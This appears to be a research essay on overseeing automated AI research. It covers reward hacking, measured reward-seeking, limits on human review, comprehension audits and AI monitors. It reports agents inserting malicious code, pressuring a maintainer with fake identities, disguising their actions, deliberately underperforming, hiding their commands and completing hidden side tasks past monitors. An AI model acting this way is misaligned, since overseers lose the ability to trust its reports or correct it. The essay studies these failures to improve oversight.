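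The final agent's reward hacking rate works out to 12 of 38 combinations, and the human-built agent's to 15. This counts against the idea that automating research must make reward hacking more common, but the sample is small. Even the final agent's rate, about one in three, is far too high for a lab to rely on the results without checking them.

Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is an instruction to prefer robust solutions, with a reminder that the model's score depends on data it cannot see. The private grading may also have favoured agents whose improvements were real. If so, the fall resulted partly from oversight that people had built into the loop, and a lab that graded agents only on scores the agents could see might not get the same benefit.

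The final agent also included a patch that AIDE² had added to the scoring script for one task. The script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the patch kept the rest of the evaluation running. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system could have exploited the script but repaired it instead. But an agent that can repair the code that grades it can also break that code, so someone needs to check such changes even when they turn out to be helpful.

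### Models that learn to side with their grader

During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a grader, usually an automated process, scores them. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and describes a way to measure it.

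Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of made-up documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The choice of style was arbitrary, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy then writes code in the style that its grader supposedly prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

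The documents had to include a conflict because models tended to assume that different authorities agreed. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

For a style f, the measure is

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)).

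R₁ is how often the model uses f when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers the alternative, and R₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. A positive Δ means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

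They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided more with the grader, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Later snapshots differed comparatively little from earlier ones when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so they had become more sensitive to the grader in particular.

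In one test of honesty, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the task. An earlier snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so Δ rose from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

The late snapshot already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before reading the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest, when its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

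Training a model to cheat on tests seems to strengthen its tendency to do what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, with a version that had learned to reward-hack. The ordinary model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the reward-hacking version's by 86.

Varied training is a common remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, but it may not correct reward-seeking. A competent reward-seeker scores just as well in the new settings, so training doesn't select against it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework by van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

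The o3 results may overstate the problem in released models, because those models receive safety training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this training is enough, since it could teach a model what graders reward in particular settings without changing the underlying tendency. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A model might follow its grader closely when writing code and much less in ordinary conversation.

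If an agent is reward-seeking, its failure rate on closely checked work may be a poor guide to its failure rate elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that reads an agent's work as a kind of grader, so the agent could behave well wherever it expects to be monitored. If a lab found few failures under close monitoring and relaxed the monitoring as a result, the failure rate might then rise.

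### Unsanctioned actions in testing and internal use

AISI's July 2026 evaluation tested how well agents could attack simulated computer networks. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with access to the open internet and with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

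Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. The agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project also created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and it left accounts that later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

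AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, then searched all the runs for similar behaviour using automated scans and expert analysis.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond what was intended. AISI also did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it thought this unnecessary for models with safety training. But some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or when the agents understood that their actions were real, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate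 of p for ordinary research.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases. Claude ran commands on a server that had a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact minimal.

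It can take a long time to find out about such actions. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent evaluations of unreleased models. The monitors found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's isolated test environment to reach outside resources, but models had exploited various mistakes in how staff configured that environment.

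These incidents blur the boundaries between honest error, reward hacking and subversion. In AISI's evaluation, the agents were still trying to complete their assigned task, as in reward hacking, and AISI regards their deception as a by-product of that effort. But the attempt to disguise earlier activity resembles subversion. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar case from Anthropic's testing of Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, with the reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

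A model can take harmful actions without trying to conceal them. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed an earlier set of security incidents and found that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions. The models had kept to the exercises they were given, and in some cases had tried to stop the task. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

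In other cases, agents have misrepresented their own actions. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI found that agents had disguised which commands they were running in about 7% of the transcripts. An overseer cannot rely on such a transcript to describe what happened. AISI, by contrast, learned of its incident from network traffic, which did not depend on the agent's account.

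### How much harm one failure does

Faster progress could raise the stakes of each decision to train a new model, because the resulting jump in capability might be much larger than it is today. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the company trained new models at the same intervals, each would be roughly twice as large a step, and precautions that were adequate for one model would be more likely to fail with the next. AISI had a similar problem. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

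A lab could instead take smaller steps more often. If it trained models twice as often, each step would be the same size as before, and faster progress would mean more decisions to review but not higher stakes for each. People could also learn from one model before training the next, but they would have half as much time.

It is also uncertain how far AI research agents will accelerate their own improvement. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an agent that AIDE² had improved was also better at improving other agents. They put a version from about halfway through the main run and the human-built agent in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach its score in fewer steps, but they consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

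The harm from a fault depends partly on how much of the work shares it. Members of a human team tend to make different mistakes, whereas a lab may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weakness. A single correction might fix every copy, but until someone finds the fault, it can affect the whole lab's work. Faults can also accumulate. In AIDE², a version of the agent that gets a lucky score can displace a better one, and every later rewrite builds on the worse version.

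Limiting what agents can do reduces the harm from each failure, and so the need for oversight. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI is adding tighter network controls and now requires a justification for giving agents internet access. For similar reasons, Chan and colleagues want companies to keep a list of what agents may do without human approval. The need for oversight may be higher if the list includes significant actions.

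Such limits also make agents less useful. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. An agent that does AI research needs access to a computing cluster to run experiments, and to the lab's code to improve it. A company that wants to automate more of its research has to grant more of these permissions.

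## Human reviewers: time, skill and understanding

A person who reviews AI research needs time to read the work, the skill to recognise a mistake, and knowledge of how the system fits together. Suppose an agent changes the order in which a training run reads its data. Reading the change may take twenty minutes. Noticing that it skips the last file takes debugging skill. Realising that another team's safety test depends on that file takes knowledge that appears nowhere in the change. Automation gives reviewers more time, at least in principle, but it also removes much of the work that builds their skill and knowledge.

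### Where the saved time goes

People who no longer write code could spend that time on review. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them, but could not determine how they used the time they saved. For almost every kind of task, staff reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, so some of the saved time went into output that needed checking. A minority spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to understand code they had not written.

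Chan and colleagues point out that automation may also lead companies to employ fewer researchers. Total review time can then fall even if each remaining researcher spends more time on review. For example, ten researchers who each spend 20% of their time on review equal two full-time reviewers. If only four remain and each spends 40%, they equal 1.6.

At Anthropic, the time available for review has not kept up with the amount of code. By March 2026 each engineer was producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) called review a bottleneck. The company responded by having a team of agents read nearly every proposed change, though a person still has to approve each one. The agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining findings by severity. A review takes about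 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

This did not remove the bottleneck, because Anthropic still described human review as one in June. The company looked back at the bugs that had led to incidents on claude.ai and estimated that automated review of every change would have found roughly one in three of them. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the rest would have got past both the automated review and the engineers.

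The 16% figure also suggests that human review was fairly limited even before agents wrote most of the code. Science has a similar problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened a paper's raw code, where the AI had found a possible error in the paper's core data. It would therefore be unfair to compare automated research with an imagined past in which experts read everything.

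AI reviews do not necessarily save human reviewers time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews changed what the developers paid attention to, and the developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. They did not finish sooner or feel more confident in their conclusions.

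Open-source projects suggest what happens when output grows but reviewers' time does not. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organisations between early 2024 and mid-2026. Among regular contributors who showed signs of using AI, the median contributor's code output tripled. Someone other than the author still reviewed most AI-assisted changes, though the rate was typically about eight percentage points below the roughly 80% for other changes. But reviewers' comments per line on AI-assisted changes fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate. Three times the code with 36% of the comments per line gives about 1.1 times as many comments per contributor. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled average, but it is consistent with reviewers doing about as much work as before, spread over three times the code.

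Human review seems to have declined most for accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk (at least 300 accepted in a quarter). People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but less than 30% later.

### Practice and the ability to spot errors

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating industrial plants affects the skills of the people who supervise them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including noticing when something has gone wrong and taking over. These are the hardest parts of the job, and operators who no longer run the plant by hand get little practice at them. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, but that their successors would not have had that chance.

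Anthropic's staff have noticed the same thing, which the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One senior engineer told Anthropic that they mostly used AI when they already knew what the right answer looked like, and that they had learned to recognize it through years of programming without AI. Someone earlier in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to develop that ability.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They think overseeing an agent is particularly difficult because the overseer is also trying to get work done with it, and the agent produces reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Developers cope with shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. This is a position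 paper, and much of the research behind it comes from other fields or from users' own reports. It makes a good case that the problem exists but cannot show how large it is in an AI lab.

The best experiment on learning is a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had access to the assistant scored 17 percentage points lower on the quiz (Cohen's d = 0.74, p = 0.01) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

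The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The effect depended on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Two others had it write their code and then asked follow-up questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more diligent participants may have done better anyway. But the difference suggests that people can delegate a task and still learn if they make the effort to understand the result.

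The trial measured how well people learned something new within about an hour, not whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. It also used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which require less thought from the user, to impair learning more.

Other recent studies mostly point the same way:

- *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had ChatGPT with 26 who did not. Those with ChatGPT performed better but retained less. They regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, against 81% in the other group.
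- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use went together with slower growth in skill for most users, but not for those linked to the rosters of elite competitions. This is a correlation, and the elite users may simply practise differently.
- Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, of whom 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Some had learned new skills with AI's help.

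Choudhuri's respondents judged their own abilities, which is weaker evidence than a quiz, but people can gain breadth from AI while losing depth. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that after using AI assistance, people often perform no better, or worse, when they work without it. It also cautions that nobody has shown that AI erodes learning at scale, because experiments are small and the data companies collect on AI use do not record what people learn.

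People also check less than they think they do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, contained a defect that made the available checks fail, or contained a defect that those checks did not detect. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the undetected defects and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

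Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI and found that repeated success made people stop checking. Checking less is a sensible way to save effort when an agent is reliable and the stakes are low. But one interviewee admitted, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly" when busy, and several realized they had stopped checking only once something had visibly gone wrong. Similarly, Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands later in a session.

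None of these studies followed professional AI researchers for months as they supervised agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists reviewers' fatigue, over-trust and skill development among the subjects that still need controlled and field studies. In the meantime, Mitchell and colleagues propose precautions such as rotating people out of oversight duty, teaching them to recognise their own fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses before important decisions. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve problems without Claude to stay in practice.

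### Knowing how the system fits together

An engineer who spends a day tracking down a bug reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant. Staff told Anthropic that this reading used to teach them how a system worked, and that they do much less of it when Claude goes straight to the problem. They also ask colleagues fewer questions. A senior engineer regretted that junior staff no longer came for help as often, although they got better answers and learned faster.

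Agents can also explain a system to people who don't know it. In Anthropic's staff survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code. Someone who asks good questions may learn an unfamiliar part of the codebase much faster than by reading the code alone. But they then depend on an AI to understand what other AI systems have built, and if its explanation leaves something out, they may have no other way to find out.

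Two OpenAI researchers describe themselves as already in this position. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, who wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that he himself barely looks at raw code. Another researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced. Roon estimated that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are personal impressions, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes any measure of how well its staff understand the work.

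### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces anything beyond an expert's understanding. The two problems overlap more than this suggests. If a lab produces N changes a week and a person needs t hours to understand each one, its reviewers can keep up only while

N × t ≤ T,

where T is the hours they have. The fictional lab from earlier fell short because N rose to 8,000. It would have fallen just as far short if it had still made 1,000 changes but each had taken four hours to understand instead of half an hour. Work becomes truly incomprehensible only when no amount of time would be enough.

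The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A lab with too much to read can hire reviewers, slow down or discard less useful work. None of these would help if its experts could not understand a result even with unlimited time.

So far, the evidence supports Bodkin and colleagues. The engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who have stopped reading most code could read similar code until recently. Reviewers in open-source projects still look at most changes but comment less on each line. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a study of AI code reviewers, provides a small example. An AI agent largely carried out the study, writing the analysis scripts, computing every statistic and drafting the paper. The three human authors each checked 30 of the 90 code patches and reviewed the analysis and the text, but no person checked how the models had classified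 the AI reviews. They could presumably have understood those classifications if they had spent the time.

Reviewers can also miss problems when there is little to review. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed silent defects while working on one small task at a time, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a single dangerous command. In both cases the output was short and a competent programmer could have understood it, so volume cannot explain the failures. The reviewers saw no reason to look harder, and giving them more time would not help much unless something also prompted them to use it.

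Reviewers can save time by checking selectively, but they need to know where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses and focus on the answers it was likely to have marked wrongly. To do the same for AI research, reviewers would need to know how agents tend to fail, which changes with each new model.

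### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which would apply their standard of unaided explanation to test whether a lab's staff still understand its research. Independent auditors would spend months inside the lab and choose what to examine, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They could choose at random or look for signs that a piece of work had received little human attention.

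The auditors would prepare in secret and then give the team short notice, so nobody could cram. The people who directed the work and accepted its results would attend a meeting of about ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence. These people could use software to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors would want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so its members would have to disclose anything they had learned since.

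The team would then pass, pass on condition that it filled certain gaps, or fail. A single critical gap would be enough to fail. If the team failed, the lab would have to stop developing the work and pause all releases that depended on it, including internal ones, until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the lab would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and withdraw affected releases. A team could appeal, but the restrictions would normally stay in force during the appeal. Individuals would not face discipline, since the threat of punishment would encourage them to hide what they did not know.

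Auditors could examine only a small sample of a lab's work. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits, which is most of a year's work for two full-time auditors, whom Bodkin and colleagues expect to manage about two audits a week. These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure they examine. Audits would therefore be good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but would probably miss a single dangerous change that nobody had understood.

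The evidence that audits would work is indirect. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, so the mere prospect of an audit might improve review. Nuclear operators have to pass examinations on the plants they run, though engineers understand nuclear plants much better than AI models. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's. They concede that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood everything or the audits were too easy.

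Even with a pilot, someone who can explain how a system works may still miss a defect in it, especially if nothing draws attention to it. A pass would show that the team could oversee the work, but the team might still not have looked carefully enough to find what was wrong.

Audits also do not directly give reviewers more time. But if a lab could not use work that its staff did not understand, it would have to slow its agents down or have them produce work that was easier to follow. This would limit N and t in the formula above, which is probably the proposal's greatest benefit. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a company racing its competitors might weaken the audits to avoid these limits. They think rules binding all the leading labs would be the strongest protection.

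### Overseeing at a higher level

Comprehension audits would require staff to know how their code behaves, but some engineers doubt that they will need to. They compare delegating code to agents with the earlier move to higher-level programming languages, which manage a computer's memory for the programmer. On this view, people could specify goals, choose experiments and judge results while agents handled the code. In the interviews at Anthropic, one engineer was glad to have learned how to build basic data structures but would now rather think about what the code makes possible. Another accepted the comparison but pointed out that most programmers had lost a deep understanding of memory after the earlier move.

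Bodkin and colleagues cite a July 2026 guide by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, that sorts organisations by how far they have adopted AI. Cherny placed Anthropic at a stage where development is automated and people step in only for exceptions. He said the company was working towards the next stage, where Claude would start most of the agents itself.

People can safely ignore a lower layer only if it is reliable and its failures are visible. Agents are much less reliable than compilers. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. A high failure rate is tolerable if someone notices each failure. When a training run crashes, a person can send the agent back to fix it without reading its code. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' results, the same people who readily caught visible failures often missed silent ones.

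People who oversee at a higher level also have to state what they want precisely enough for someone to check it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this on a very small scale, with sets of five Python functions that each contained one planted bug. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, Claude found all of them. When spotting a bug required knowledge of the field the code was for, AI reviewers without a specification caught anywhere from none to all of them, depending on the bug and the model. One function used the wrong method to interpolate between rates, and in all five reviews the AI reviewer criticised something else and declared the implementation correct. A specification would have stated which method to use, but a person who has delegated all the detailed work may no longer know which details to include in one.

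More information about an agent's actions would not be enough either. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegated tasks go wrong, users reported agents that exceeded their authority or misrepresented what they had done. The study recommends that interfaces compare an agent's behaviour with how the user expected it to carry out the task, so that the user can see any departure as a failure.

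Managers are perhaps a closer comparison than compilers, because they supervise fallible people whose work they don't read in full. But a manager can ask the person who did the work, and other people on the team usually understand it. When agents do the work and only other agents read it, there may be no person to ask about it.

The case for higher-level oversight is strong where fixed checks cover what matters, as they can when an agent speeds up training code. It is weaker where an agent writes an evaluation or cleans a dataset, because a mistake there can produce a plausible score. Someone still has to check the work behind that score before people use it to choose the next experiment.

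## AI systems that monitor AI systems

Companies already leave much of the checking of AI agents to AI monitors, which can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier agent monitors another, alongside older tools such as network security software.

AI monitors could narrow the oversight gap because a company can run more copies of them as the amount of work to check grows. How much they narrow it depends on how much they miss and how people respond to their warnings.

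### From an agent's action to a person's decision

Suppose an agent preparing a training run finds the disk full and makes room by deleting a folder of old files, which holds the only copy of another team's test results. To catch this, a company first needs a record of it. The software that runs the agent can save every command, its output, and the agent's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. The company can also keep records that the agent does not write, such as the storage system's log of deletions. AISI discovered its July incident through a record of this kind.

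Next, the monitor reads some of the record. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), it receives the agent's assigned task, a transcript of what the agent did, and instructions on what to look for. Under these instructions, the monitor should flag behaviour such as pursuing a different task or hacking that the assignment doesn't require, but not steps that the assignment would normally involve. Clearing disk space looks like a normal step, so a monitor with only this information would probably not flag the deletion. To recognise the problem, it would also need to know who owned the folder.

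The monitor then gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the agent strayed from its task, and the system flags any run that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also raises more false alarms. METR set the threshold separately for each pairing of monitor and agent, so that the monitor would flag 5% of the runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. For one strong monitor the threshold was 0.12, so the system could flag a run even if its score seemed low.

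A live monitor holds each command until it has scored it, so it could stop an agent from deleting files. But this slows the agent down, and the monitor has to score the command without seeing the rest of the episode. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can take longer and review the whole episode, but only after the files are gone. A company can use both, with live checks for irreversible actions and later review for patterns that emerge over many steps.

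According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), detection can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. Before a flag reaches a person, further filters may discard it as a false alarm. The reviewer then has to recognise that the behaviour is a problem. A harmful action can slip through at any of these stages, so the chance that a person catches it is a product:

P(person catches it) = coverage × P(flagged) × P(kept by later filters) × P(recognised by the reviewer)

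Coverage is the share of actions the monitor reads. Each later term is the chance of passing that stage after passing the earlier ones. With invented values of 100%, 90%, 80% and 80%, people would catch about 58% of harmful actions, even though the monitor flags 90%.

Someone also has to be able to stop the work. A live monitor can block a single command, but the agent usually then continues its task. Halting the agent, or the training run it is working on, is a bigger decision. A reviewer needs the authority to make it, as AISI's staff had in July, or a quick way to reach someone with that authority.

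This kind of monitoring targets agents that go beyond their task. A monitor like METR's would not flag an agent that stays within its task but uses the wrong statistical test. Finding that error takes a reviewer with different instructions, such as the agents that read proposed code changes at Anthropic. A company could therefore monitor every action its agents take and still have little idea whether their research is sound.

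### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public be able to track how well AI companies oversee their agents. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives the company's own figures for August. About 30,000 agents were active at once on its most heavily used internal platform alone. Monitors covered all of the agents' actions and blocked about one in 47,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

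Full coverage is a real achievement, since no company could hire enough people to read the output of 30,000 agents. The block rate is much less informative, because very different situations can produce the same rate. Here are three invented ones, each with 47 million actions and 1,000 blocks:

| | Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions that pass |
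|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate monitor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcautious monitor, well-behaved agents | 10 | 10 | 990 | 0 |
| Poor monitor, badly behaved agents | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 99,000 |

Changes in the block rate are just as ambiguous. If the rate halved next month, the agents might be behaving better or the monitor might be missing more. The agents might also be splitting their work into more small, harmless steps, which would lower the rate without making the work any safer.

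The number of human reviews is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the agents do. Suppose, as an invented rate, that each of the 30,000 agents took one action a minute around the clock. They would take about 302 million actions a week, and the monitors would block about 6,400. Fifty reviews would then be fewer than one per hundred blocks. That could be enough if the automated stages pick the right fifty cases for people to review.

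To find out what its monitors miss, a company has to test them on harmful actions it already knows about. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this with artificial transcripts containing the kinds of action a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag these transcripts. But a later filter can still discard a flagged transcript, so the share of transcripts that reach a person would be a more useful figure. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic would need to publish detection rates for known misbehaviour and let independent testers test the system for outsiders to be able to check the oversight figures.

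OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents in a similar way. A separate model reads the agents' transcripts after they have acted, and people examine what it flags. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is reassuring about blatant misbehaviour, but employees may notice only the blatant cases. Suppose 100 transcripts contain misbehaviour, employees flag the ten most obvious, and the monitor flags those ten and 30 others. The monitor would have flagged everything the employees did and still missed 60 of the 100.

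Anthropic has been less confident in its defences than the 100% figure might suggest. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* quotes a company post saying that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". One reason the company gave was that its use of agents had outgrown traditional ways of monitoring them.

### Finding rare harm among millions of actions

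Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a week, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each week, people therefore receive 90 flags for harmful actions and about 10,000 for harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct.

In general, if a fraction π of actions is harmful, the monitor catches a fraction c of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then

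share of flags that are real = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

When harm is very rare, this share depends mostly on f. Improving the monitor from catching 90% of harmful actions to catching 100% would add only ten real flags. For half the flags to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 111,000. The fictional lab from earlier had a much easier problem because 0.5% of its changes were dangerous, while only 0.001% of the actions here are harmful. One in 25 of the lab's flags was real, even though its monitor missed 20% of dangerous changes.

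At five minutes each, reading all 10,090 flags would take about 840 hours a week, the work of 21 full-time reviewers. A large AI company could afford that, but the reviewers would see more than a hundred false alarms for every real problem. Like Anthropic's paid testers, they might well grow less careful over time and start to dismiss real problems too.

The company could add a second, slower monitor that rereads only the flagged actions, with more context. If the second monitor discards 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real flags, people receive about 181 flags a week, of which 81 are real. Their work becomes manageable and more interesting. But 19 harmful actions now escape each week instead of ten, and the company won't notice the increase if it reports only the first monitor's catch rate.

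A monitor can do better when harmful actions come in groups, as most did in AISI's July evaluation, because a warning about any of them can expose the rest. If an effort takes k actions and the monitor catches each with probability c, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

A monitor that catches 30% of harmful actions would catch at least one step of a ten-step plan 97% of the time, if each detection were independent. In practice the chance would be lower, because an innocent explanation that gets the first step past the monitor may get the others past it too. Early detection is also more useful than late detection, since the first few steps may already do the damage.

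### The relative strength of monitor and agent

There are good reasons to hope that monitors will keep up with the agents they watch. Monitors cost less than people and do not get bored. They can also improve with each new generation of models, since a company that builds a better agent can use the same model as a better monitor. But the agents improve too, so the monitors' effectiveness depends largely on how capable they are relative to the agents.

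METR's study tested this directly by giving each agent a main task, which was disclosed to the monitor, and a side task, which was hidden from it. As a stand-in for sabotage, the agent had to complete the side task without the monitor flagging the run, and METR measured how often it succeeded. The six main tasks ranged from looking up a number on Wikipedia to a machine-learning exercise that takes a person several hours. Some of the nine side tasks were trivial, such as counting the odd numbers in a short list, while others were closer to real harm, such as installing software with a known security hole.

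METR ranks models by their time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Models with longer horizons were better monitors and, as agents, were also better at completing side tasks undetected. When monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's predicted how often the agent succeeded.

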